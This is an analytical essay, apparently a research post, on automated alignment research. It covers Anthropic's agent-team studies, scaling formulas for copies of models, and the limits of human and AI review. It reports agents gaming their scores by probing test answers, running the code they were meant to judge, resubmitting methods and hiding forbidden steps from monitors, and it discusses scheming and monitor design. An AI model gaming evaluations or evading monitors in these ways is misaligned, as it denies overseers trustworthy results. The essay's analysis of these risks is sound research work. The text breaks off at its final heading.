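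The teacher was a small Qwen model, and the student was a newer one about eight times as large. The agents had to train the student to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, using examples labelled by the teacher, some of them wrongly. A student that simply copied the teacher would also copy its mistakes, so the agents had to find a training method that made better use of what the student had already learned.

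Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy if trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. A student that reaches 70% with only the teacher's help has a PGR of 0.5.

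Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers or AARs, reached 0.97 within five days. They ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training models.

If the agents worked at human speed, their 800 hours would be 0.4 researcher-years. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how fast the agents worked, and we can't infer it from the comparison with the two humans, because the humans spent less time and were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the humans worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' time.

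Each agent had its own isolated workspace, where it could propose an idea, write the code and train the student. It then sent the student's answers to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. Nobody told them what order to work in. In earlier trial runs, agents did worse with a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, because it led them to run full experiments before checking whether an idea was sound.

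Many of the methods the agents found were fairly simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more cautiously on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another trained the student only on the half whose labels seemed to best fit how it already grouped similar texts, and reached 0.75. The authors had expected many of the agents' successful approaches to fail.

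### How well the methods transferred

To check whether the agents' methods were exploiting quirks of one dataset, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to maths and coding problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. Anthropic reported that the other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. That method relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

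The authors also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was one that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would have done on a large model. The authors suspect they didn't get good enough initial judgements from Sonnet 4, because they had tried only one simple way of asking for them.

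The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see whether they worked. Agents also worked out the correct answers to the five test questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

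Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the authors had predicted the tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. A larger team could make this problem worse, because each submission can reveal a little about the correct answers, and a thousand agents would make far more submissions than nine.

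### Ten failures, with five agents on each

Anthropic built on this experiment in August 2026 with a study of ten alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure for up to 48 hours. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Existing tests measure most of these failures, so the agents again had a score to improve.

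Before the agents started, four copies of a smaller model surveyed the published research. Each agent then repeated the same cycle:

1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, and chose a method to try.
2. It wrote a short paper explaining the method, before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions as training data or copying answers from a stronger model.
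4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the whole team.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined results from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero. The share closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

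For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly persisted in open-ended audits, in which another AI model talked to the trained model and tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

The methods may have made the models worse at following precise instructions. All ten reported models scored lower on this, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check used too few questions to detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

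The results also depended on people choosing good tests. Chen and colleagues gave each of three eight-agent teams one test for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, and each made good progress on its own test. But on average, each team's winning method made almost no difference on three tests the team hadn't seen. More agents would have produced more methods aimed at the same narrow tests.

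An AI monitor read the agents' working records and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none was among the methods the study reported. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed some cheating. The authors also point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

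### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours for a team of five. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs that trained the models, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

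The comparison favours the agents, however. The humans each described a method in writing and never learned its score, so they couldn't improve it. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, saw every score, and kept the best. When scores are noisy, the highest of 150 will partly reflect luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to outscore the humans.

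The authors acknowledge most of these limits and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. They suggest dividing the work so that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

### Twelve agents for a week

The largest teams in the study had twelve agents. One team spent a week working on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another did the same with a 72-billion-parameter open model. Each agent had its own eight GPUs, so each team used 96. The teams had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at the same time without making any of them significantly worse.

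Both teams reduced all ten, but their progress slowed. On the larger model, the score rose to 20 out of 100 in the first day and 39 by the third. That team found its best method 80 hours before the end, and none of its 112 later submissions beat it. On the smaller model, the score reached 17 in the first day and only 22 by the end of the week.

The agents could have scored much higher by making the models refuse more requests. One method for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48, but it failed the researchers' checks because the model had started refusing harmless requests. Most rejected submissions failed for this reason. Chen and colleagues don't consider 22 a demonstrated limit, and a longer search or a bigger team might have found a method that made the model safer without more refusals.

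In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This was the closest either experiment came to the process Leike had described at OpenAI, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

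In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been improving its score on that same audit, which covered only the ten failures in the study. Anthropic's training has to prevent many other kinds of bad behaviour, so these figures don't show that Sonnet 5 could replace that training.

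### Does a bigger team do better?

The table shows how much labour the teams supplied. The August figures assume that the agents worked for the whole time available. The last column assumes that agents work as fast as humans, which neither study measured.

| | Agents in a team | Duration | Agent-hours | Researcher-years at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 9 | 5 days | 800 | 0.4 |
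| Chen and colleagues, one failure | 5 | up to 48 hours | up to 240 | up to 0.12 |
| Chen and colleagues, larger models | 12 | 7 days | up to 2,016 | up to 1 |

Comparing these teams can't isolate the effect of adding agents, because the teams also differed in their tasks, models and computing power for experiments. The studies do contain some evidence on whether several copies of one model work like several different researchers.

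In April, Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem. Each agent in one team received a different starting direction. An agent might be told only to combine two existing approaches, and *Import AI 454*, by Clark, quotes the researchers' description of the directions as "very ambiguous and short". The other team received no directions, and its agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, although the other still scored almost three times the human baseline.

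Nine undirected copies therefore seem to have explored less than nine people with different backgrounds might have. A few words of direction helped, which suggests a company could get more from its copies with little effort.

The August study makes this less certain. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of five-agent team on jailbreaks, running each kind seven times. The agents started with no human idea, the same idea, or a different idea each. Methods were more varied at first in the teams given five different ideas, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

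One possible explanation is that the human ideas were detailed proposals, which the agents had to implement before trying anything else, whereas the April directions barely constrained them. The August agents also all read the same survey of earlier research. The April result comes from a single team of each kind, so it could partly be luck. The August comparison is better evidence because the runs were repeated, but it involved a different task.

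Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of human guidance on all seven failures for which they had human ideas. The 30 runs that started from a human idea performed similarly to the 30 that didn't. With the usual five agents per run, this comparison used about 300 agents in total, but they worked in separate teams, so it doesn't show what 300 agents could achieve together.

Sharing results may help a team benefit from its size. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a team working on sycophancy, it closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, a drop of about six points. But they ran each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version can differ by more than that. In the same tests, a team without internet access but with a ready-made survey closed 29.4%, more than the team that had everything. It is hard to see why losing internet access would help, so chance probably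 had a large effect on these scores.

In the main August runs, teams reached an average of about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places in the rankings. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking did about as well in the audit as the winner. On prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document are meant to take over the model, the middle method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. A larger team might have reached this level sooner without getting far beyond it. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the small models couldn't become much safer with so little training.

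Anthropic is more hopeful about using large numbers of agents. It suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for AI's lack of research taste, because agents that run many cheap experiments may find by chance the ideas an expert would have chosen. This seems plausible when a computer can score each idea within hours, but less so when people have to judge them.

### Nine agents, not thousands

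In their April study, Wen and colleagues used teams of nine automated alignment researchers. They wrote that running thousands could "in principle" compress months of human research into hours. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, mistakenly says they reported running thousands in parallel. Lermen's main argument, about how little of an AI workforce's output people could read, doesn't depend on the exact number.

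Divided among 1,000 agents, this project's 800 hours of work comes to 48 minutes each, but thousands of agents couldn't have finished it that quickly. Training the student once could take almost two hours, so some agents wouldn't have had time to complete one experiment. The agents would also have had little time to learn from one another's results, which the nine agents did over five days.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

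Anthropic runs thousands of AI agents, but for its research and engineering in general. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform, 2,500 times as many as the largest AAR team had. Together, they would accumulate 800 hours of combined running time, the total for the April experiment, in about a minute and a half.

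Thirty thousand copies is already within the range Greenblatt imagines for hand-off, and about a seventh of the workforce OpenBrain has in March 2027 in AI 2027. But the agents in those two scenarios are much more capable, work at 30 or 50 times human speed, and run research projects largely by themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

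Anthropic did not say how many of the 30,000 agents work on alignment. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for research carried out by AI. If the agents were divided in the latter proportion, about 3,600 would work on safety. This is a rough estimate, because the 30,000 include agents doing ordinary engineering, and safety work covers more than alignment. Safety's true share could also be higher, since Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work.

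Automated systems do most of the checking at this scale. A monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system looks for problems afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

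## How much does alignment research gain from more copies and higher speed?

In August 2026 Anthropic was running 2,500 times as many agents as it had put in its largest team of automated alignment researchers. If all of them had joined that team, it would have done far less than 2,500 times as much useful work. Forecasters who model automated research usually assume that research labour grows in proportion to each copy's speed, but much more slowly with the number of copies. By their estimates, running a hundred times as many copies is worth about as much as making each copy 4 to 25 times faster. Experiments and human review limit how much of this labour turns into progress, and review is likely to limit alignment research more than other AI research.

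### Putting a value on extra copies

The usual formula is:

effective labour = copies^λ × speed

The power λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. If it were 1, twice as many copies would do twice as much useful work. A lower value reflects parallel loss, which happens when copies try the same ideas or wait for one another's results. The formula applies no such penalty to speed, because a copy that works ten times as fast finishes a chain of steps in a tenth of the time, even if each step depends on the one before.

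With λ = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of the number of copies. A company that goes from 100 copies to 10,000 gets ten times the effective labour (√10,000 ÷ √100 = 10). It would get the same gain by making its original 100 copies ten times faster.

Forecasters have chosen quite different values for λ, on little evidence. The takeoff model that Open Philanthropy published in 2023 uses 0.7. According to a discussion titled *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering this to 0.1 delays full automation by two to five years, depending on the other settings. At 0.1, a hundred times as many copies would be worth only 1.6 times as much. The AI Futures Project's newer model uses about 0.5 for coding labour. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), data support only some of the model's values, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

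In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland let λ fall as the workforce grows. Their comparison of imaginary companies is roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. In the comments, Greenblatt also tried 0.4, which was around the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed it came from studies of software engineering.

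| λ | Where it appears | Value of 100 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Open Philanthropy; Greenblatt and Lifland, up to 4,000 researchers | 25x |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Project, for coding | 10x |
| 0.4 | Greenblatt, as a harsh case | 6x |
| 0.3 | Greenblatt and Lifland, above 4,000 researchers | 4x |

These differences can affect how a company should use its chips. In the AI 2027 forecasters' example, 1,000 chips could run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are each thirty times faster. The small, fast workforce does a fifteenth of the raw labour. If λ is 0.7, it also does less effective labour than the large workforce, by a factor of 2.4. But it does 1.4 times as much if λ is 0.5, and 2.6 times as much if λ is 0.4. The two are equal when λ is about 0.56, near the middle of the range of published guesses, so those guesses don't show which workforce is better.

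In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, objects to using any fixed power. A fixed power implies that a company can make research go as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. He argues that no number of engineers with today's tools could, in ten minutes, double the productivity of a factory that builds robots, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

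He concludes that a field can productively use only a limited number of researchers at any given time. Better tools raise that limit, and he cites Anthropic's work on coordinating teams of agents as an example, but developing such tools also takes research. AI researchers could start with a much higher limit than people, because a new copy needs no training and can share code and experiment logs with the others.

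Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how high the ceiling is. He suggests giving the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to increasingly large groups of agents for the same length of time. At some size, the extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Until someone runs this test, any estimate of λ for AI researchers is a guess based mainly on how people work together.

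### Work that has to wait

Amdahl's law also limits the gain from extra labour when part of the research time is waiting. Suppose that waiting takes up a fifth of a project and that effective labour grows by a factor of *L*. The project then goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ *L*)

Ten times the labour makes the project 3.6 times faster, and a hundred times makes it 4.8 times faster, but no amount of labour can make it more than five times faster. This limit applies to both higher speed and extra copies, but approaching it takes a much larger increase in copies than in speed. With λ = 0.5, the company needs 100 times as many copies to go 3.6 times faster and 10,000 times as many to go 4.8 times faster.

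Training runs are probably the longest wait. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one can take three months or more. A year-long project that includes a three-month run can go at most four times faster. Researchers might avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much progress they could make this way.

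Waiting for human judgement can also slow research. Liang (2026) models a person working with an AI agent on a task made up of many small decisions. Some of these are new to the agent, so the person has to make them. As long as the share of new decisions stays above zero, the amount of human work grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better agent reduces the human work per decision but doesn't change this proportionality. The result follows from simple assumptions and not from data. If it holds for alignment research, a company that gives its agents a hundred times as much work will need a hundred times as much human judgement.

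### Sharing a fixed amount of experiment compute

Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate what a huge workforce could achieve without more computing power. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power but very different staff. The table measures computing power in H100-years, the work that one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year. The last row is the total computing power divided by the staff's combined years of work.

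| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100-years for each year of one researcher's work | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. SlowCorp has a fifth as many people, none better than today's median researcher, and only a week to work. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers are as good as the hundred best people in the world and work 50 times as fast, nights and weekends included, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

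Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He argues that if having less labour hurts a company that much, having more should help about as much. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

This gain is large, but much smaller than the gain in labour. With λ = 0.3, having 50 times as many researchers multiplies AutomatedCorp's effective labour by 3.2, and their speed multiplies it by another 50. That gives the company about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, even before counting the higher quality of its staff, but only an eighth of this gain turns into faster progress. Each AutomatedCorp researcher-year comes with only one H100-year of computing, about a fifth of which goes to running the researcher.

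Commenters on *Slow corporations* doubted that the effect of losing labour shows what gaining it would do. One pointed out that AI companies have adapted their methods to the number of people and chips they have now. SlowCorp would struggle partly because those methods wouldn't suit it, and that is little evidence about what AutomatedCorp could do. Another thought that the scarce resource might be experiments on models close in size to the best ones. This commenter argued that nobody could have invented today's reasoning models through endless experiments on GPT-2, because GPT-2 wasn't smart enough to learn to reason.

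Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim to build a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, a loss he thought a fast enough company could accept. The disagreement is about a hypothetical company, and neither side has an experiment to settle it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones.

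Alignment researchers have their own reason for needing large models. If a model is too weak to plan a deception, researchers can't use it to test whether a training method would prevent one. In addition, one of the methods that Anthropic's agents found on small models made no clear difference when applied to Claude Sonnet 4.

In the AI Futures Project's model, extra coding labour helps less as experiment compute runs short, and further acceleration comes mainly from research taste. One of the forecasters adds that a project with vast amounts of labour could move towards research that takes more thought and fewer experiments. In alignment, this would largely mean conceptual work, such as deciding what counts as deception or whether a test measures it. This work needs little compute, but it is the hardest kind of alignment work for people to judge.

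### When many attempts help

A search for better training methods is easy to divide. Each agent can try a different method, and a program can score them all in the same way. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute call tasks with clear standards of success "crisp". Writing the code for an experiment and proving a mathematical result are also crisp.

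A task is "fuzzy" if experts can reasonably disagree about whether a result is good. Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does, because a company can't give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. It has to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real model. A thousand copies could propose many definitions of deception in an afternoon, but someone would still have to decide which one to use.

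Most projects include some tasks that can be divided among many copies and some that depend on judgement. In red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, agents can try millions of prompts at once, but somebody has to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to look for and what a strange answer means. If every copy makes the same poor decision, a larger search will miss the same problems.

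Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for AI's lack of research taste. This can work when the scoring is reliable. If an expert's ideas succeed one time in ten and an agent's one time in a thousand, the agent needs a hundred times as many attempts to find as many good ideas. That may be worthwhile if each attempt takes little compute. In Anthropic's August study, each attempt took about 30 minutes on one GPU, so all 1,601 used roughly 800 GPU-hours of training. If each had needed 1,000 GPUs for a week, the total would have been about 31,000 GPU-years.

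The suggestion fails when people can't score the ideas reliably. In an invented case, one idea in a thousand works, and reviewers recognize every good idea but also accept 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, they will accept about one that works and ten that don't. Out of 100,000, they will accept 100 that work and about 1,000 that don't. The company gets a hundred times as many good ideas, but about 91% of the ideas it accepts still don't work. To lower that share, it needs better reviewers or agents that produce better ideas.

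Doing more research can therefore make up for weak judgement about which ideas to try, but not about which results to believe. A company that accepts a bad idea for making a chatbot faster will soon notice that the chatbot isn't faster, but if it mistakenly accepts an argument that a model is safe, it may not discover the error until the model is in use.

### Errors that every copy shares

Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if none of the AI researchers is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan much like those of Leike, Carlsmith and Clymer, in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Before deploying each generation, the company estimates the probability that it is not scheming.

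They list three ways for the plan to fail:

- the agents may already be scheming and sabotage the research;
- the agents and the people working with them may not find a way to align the next generation;
- they may think they have found a way when they haven't.

More copies could clearly help with only one of these, the failure to find a solution. The company then knows it has failed and can add labour or wait. Bowkis and colleagues focus on false success, where the company has no reason to do either.

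AI agents doing alignment research will probably make mistakes that people are especially bad at catching. Developers train the agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice but leaves the rest. Some mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could tip off the model that it is being tested. Reviewers who had never seen a colleague do this might not think to check for it.

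Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If they all depend on a theory that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%, and adding more papers based on that theory wouldn't reduce this minimum.

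A standard formula in statistics shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of numbers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the judgements of *n* copies is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent judges, and a million are worth just under ten. The power formula for effective labour has no such ceiling, so it may describe the search for ideas reasonably well but greatly overstate how much copies add to the evidence that a model is safe.

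Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share biases too. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Physicists corrected this mistake because later experiments contradicted the theory. In alignment research, releasing a dangerous model could be the experiment that exposes a shared mistake.

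Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how strongly the errors of real copies are correlated. A company could also reduce the correlation. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Niels Bohr together did more for quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins would have done in the same time, and today's copies are more like the hundred Einsteins. But he expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can change a model much more easily than a person. By the formula above, adding copies can't raise the ceiling, but lowering the correlation from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise it from ten independent judges to a hundred.

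### Can people train AI to do research they can't judge?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth shares Yudkowsky's doubt that people who can't judge alignment research could train an AI to do it well. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Clymer summarizes their concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

Grading research may be easier than doing it, but perhaps not by enough. Clymer cites the 2021 debates between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Both made reasonable points, and many onlookers couldn't tell who was right. AI researchers might produce many arguments that are this hard to judge.

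Clymer replies that developers don't need to know the right answers if they can recognize good ways of looking for them. They could reward an agent for changing its mind when the evidence changes and for saying what it is unsure about. They would train it on questions where the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. He calls this "training for truth-seeking".

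The developers would then test the agents on forecasts and on discoveries left out of their training data, much as in Clymer's earlier proposal. For an important decision, such as whether to release a model, they would consult a "parliament" of agents trained in slightly different ways. The agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the question and give a joint answer.

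This depends on the agents not being seriously misaligned at the start, and not becoming so as they move from questions people can grade to questions people can't. Clymer admits that both conditions are uncertain. An agent that has learned to please its graders could do as well on the student loan question as an aligned one. Clymer thinks researchers still have to find ways to rule this out, and that doing so should be AI safety researchers' main focus.

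One commenter thought Clymer had misunderstood the critics' complaint about "slop", by which they meant work whose flaws are subtle enough that it is hard to tell from good work, not work that is obviously bad. The commenter had found that correcting AI-written code for unusual algorithms could take longer than writing the code from scratch. Clymer answered that the agents would learn to look for subtle flaws too. But people can train them to do this only with flaws that people can find, so his answer again relies on the agents carrying the habit over to harder cases.

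Neither the objection nor the reply depends on having many copies. If Yudkowsky and Wentworth are right, a larger workforce will produce more misleading research, whereas a fairly small one could answer Clymer's most important questions if he is right. A parliament of 20 agents, each doing the equivalent of a year of human research, would do 20 researcher-years of work. At 10x speed, they could finish it in just over eight days. Clymer wants several agents because their different training may cancel out some of their biases, and a thousand more copies of the same 20 would add little to that.

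### Ten thousand agents and a thousand readers

Even if people could recognize good alignment research when they saw it, they would have time to look at very little of it. Lermen estimates how little. He assumes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second:

10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10¹² tokens a day

He compares this with 1,000 researchers who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week:

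1,000 people × 250 words × 2,400 minutes = 600 million words a week, or about 10⁸ a day

The agents write about 10,000 times more than the people can read, so it hardly matters that a token is a little shorter than a word. Lermen calculates that the ratio will reach about a million by 2030 if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate.

Lermen's speed of a thousand tokens a second is fast, but even at 45 tokens a second, the speed of the slower copies in the AI 2027 forecasters' example, the agents would write about 450 times as much as the people could read. Running fewer copies wouldn't solve the problem either, because a single agent at Lermen's speed produces 86 million tokens a day, enough to keep several hundred people reading full time.

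The estimate overstates the difficulty of the task, because most of those tokens are the agents' thoughts and rough work, and people supervise human researchers without reading their every thought. If each agent summarized its day in a 10,000-word report, the 10,000 reports would total 100 million words, and the 1,000 people could just about read them all. They would then depend on the reports being accurate and leaving out nothing important. Lermen also expects readers to become careless after the first few rounds of reports turn out to be correct, as people often do when they supervise reliable machines.

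The obvious solution is to have AI systems do most of the reading, as Anthropic already does with its own agents. AI reviewers are as easy to copy as AI researchers, so they can keep up with the volume. They are most useful for crisp tasks, where they can rerun an experiment, look for test questions in the training data or check each step of a proof. Mistakes in such work leave evidence that a reviewer can find without especially good judgement.

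AI reviewers help less when the evidence isn't in the text. Lermen cites tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model said it might be in a test, but tools that read its internal activity found signs of this suspicion in 29%. A reviewer that only read the model's words would have missed most of these cases. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in a form that neither people nor other models can read.

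For fuzzy tasks, the reviewers need the same judgement that the researchers may lack. If the reviewers are copies of the same model, they will tend to accept the same mistakes, however many reviewers there are. Lermen adds that a reliable AI overseer is something alignment research is supposed to produce, so a company can't assume it will have one when it starts.

Another approach is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to a single point, which a person then decides. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions of these methods are enough for judging whether a model is safe. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how well results from a weak model apply to a strong one. The answers will also depend on one another, and the methods don't specify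 how to combine dependent answers.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of research that people have to judge. An agent would regularly condense a large collection of papers into a few new ones meant to preserve its findings. To score the new papers, a separate agent would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could then read everything that mattered. But if the whole collection relied on a false assumption, the new papers could score perfectly and still repeat it.

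They also propose a way to measure how much AI reviewers help. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find the errors with AI help. If the second team repeated the exercise with more copies of its reviewer, and then with reviewers trained by different developers, it could compare how much each change helped.

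## Could more time replace more copies?

A hundred AI researchers working for one month do as much raw labour as ten working for ten months. Planners propose much larger workforces than that mostly because they expect AI companies to be short of time. If the companies slowed down, or moved more of their existing AI labour to safety, they might need far fewer copies.

How many fewer copies would be needed depends on how much work there is, which nobody knows. If a task would take 100 people ten years, a few dozen fast copies could in principle finish it within six months, but it might take a few thousand if they often duplicated one another's work.

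### The argument for keeping pace

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which speed up the next round. In the safety loop, AI systems help with alignment research, risk evaluation and other work that keeps AI development safe. He pictures a company with a capability frontier (the most powerful system it has built) and a safety range (the systems it knows how to make safe). The company has to keep the frontier inside the range all the way to superintelligence. If AI drives the capability loop while people do the safety work alone, the frontier will probably move outside the range.

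The argument for a large automated safety workforce goes like this:

1. Making much more capable AI safe will take a great deal of work.
2. There will be little time to do it.
3. Meanwhile, many fast AI systems will be doing capabilities research.
4. Safety research will therefore need a comparable amount of labour, which only AI can supply.

Carlsmith doesn't take the last step. He thinks relying on slow, scarce humans for the safety work would likely lead to disaster, "unless we only need small amounts of this labor" or companies substantially hold back capabilities. This is a reason to automate safety research, but it doesn't show how large the automated workforce should be.

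He doesn't estimate how large the task is, but he thinks it would be unwise to count on it being easy. Even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough, in which case more copies at that level wouldn't help.

AI 2027's slowdown ending comes closest to a published estimate. Its guess could mean about 3,000 researcher-years of human work, but the project it describes is fictional. One critic of Carlsmith sees no reason to think that the remaining safety work is much smaller than the capabilities work needed to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If so, safety might need about half of all AI research labour, though the critic doesn't give any numbers either.

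There is better evidence that time will be short. Amodei (2026) wrote in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Two months later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. At twice the speed, safety researchers would have six months to prepare for what would otherwise be a year's progress.

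AI systems are also doing a growing share of capabilities research. But safety research has to keep up with the rate at which models improve, and that rate grows much more slowly than the number of copies improving them.

Keeping pace also doesn't require equal labour unless the two tasks are equally large. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 20,000 researcher-years of capabilities research and 1,000 of safety research. A company could finish both at the same time by giving safety about 5% of its AI labour. The same share would work with a thousand copies or a million, as long as both kinds of research lost about the same proportion of their labour to duplication and waiting. Keeping pace therefore depends mainly on safety's share of the workforce. The absolute number of copies becomes important when the company faces a deadline it doesn't control, such as the date when a rival will catch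 up.

### Copies against the deadline

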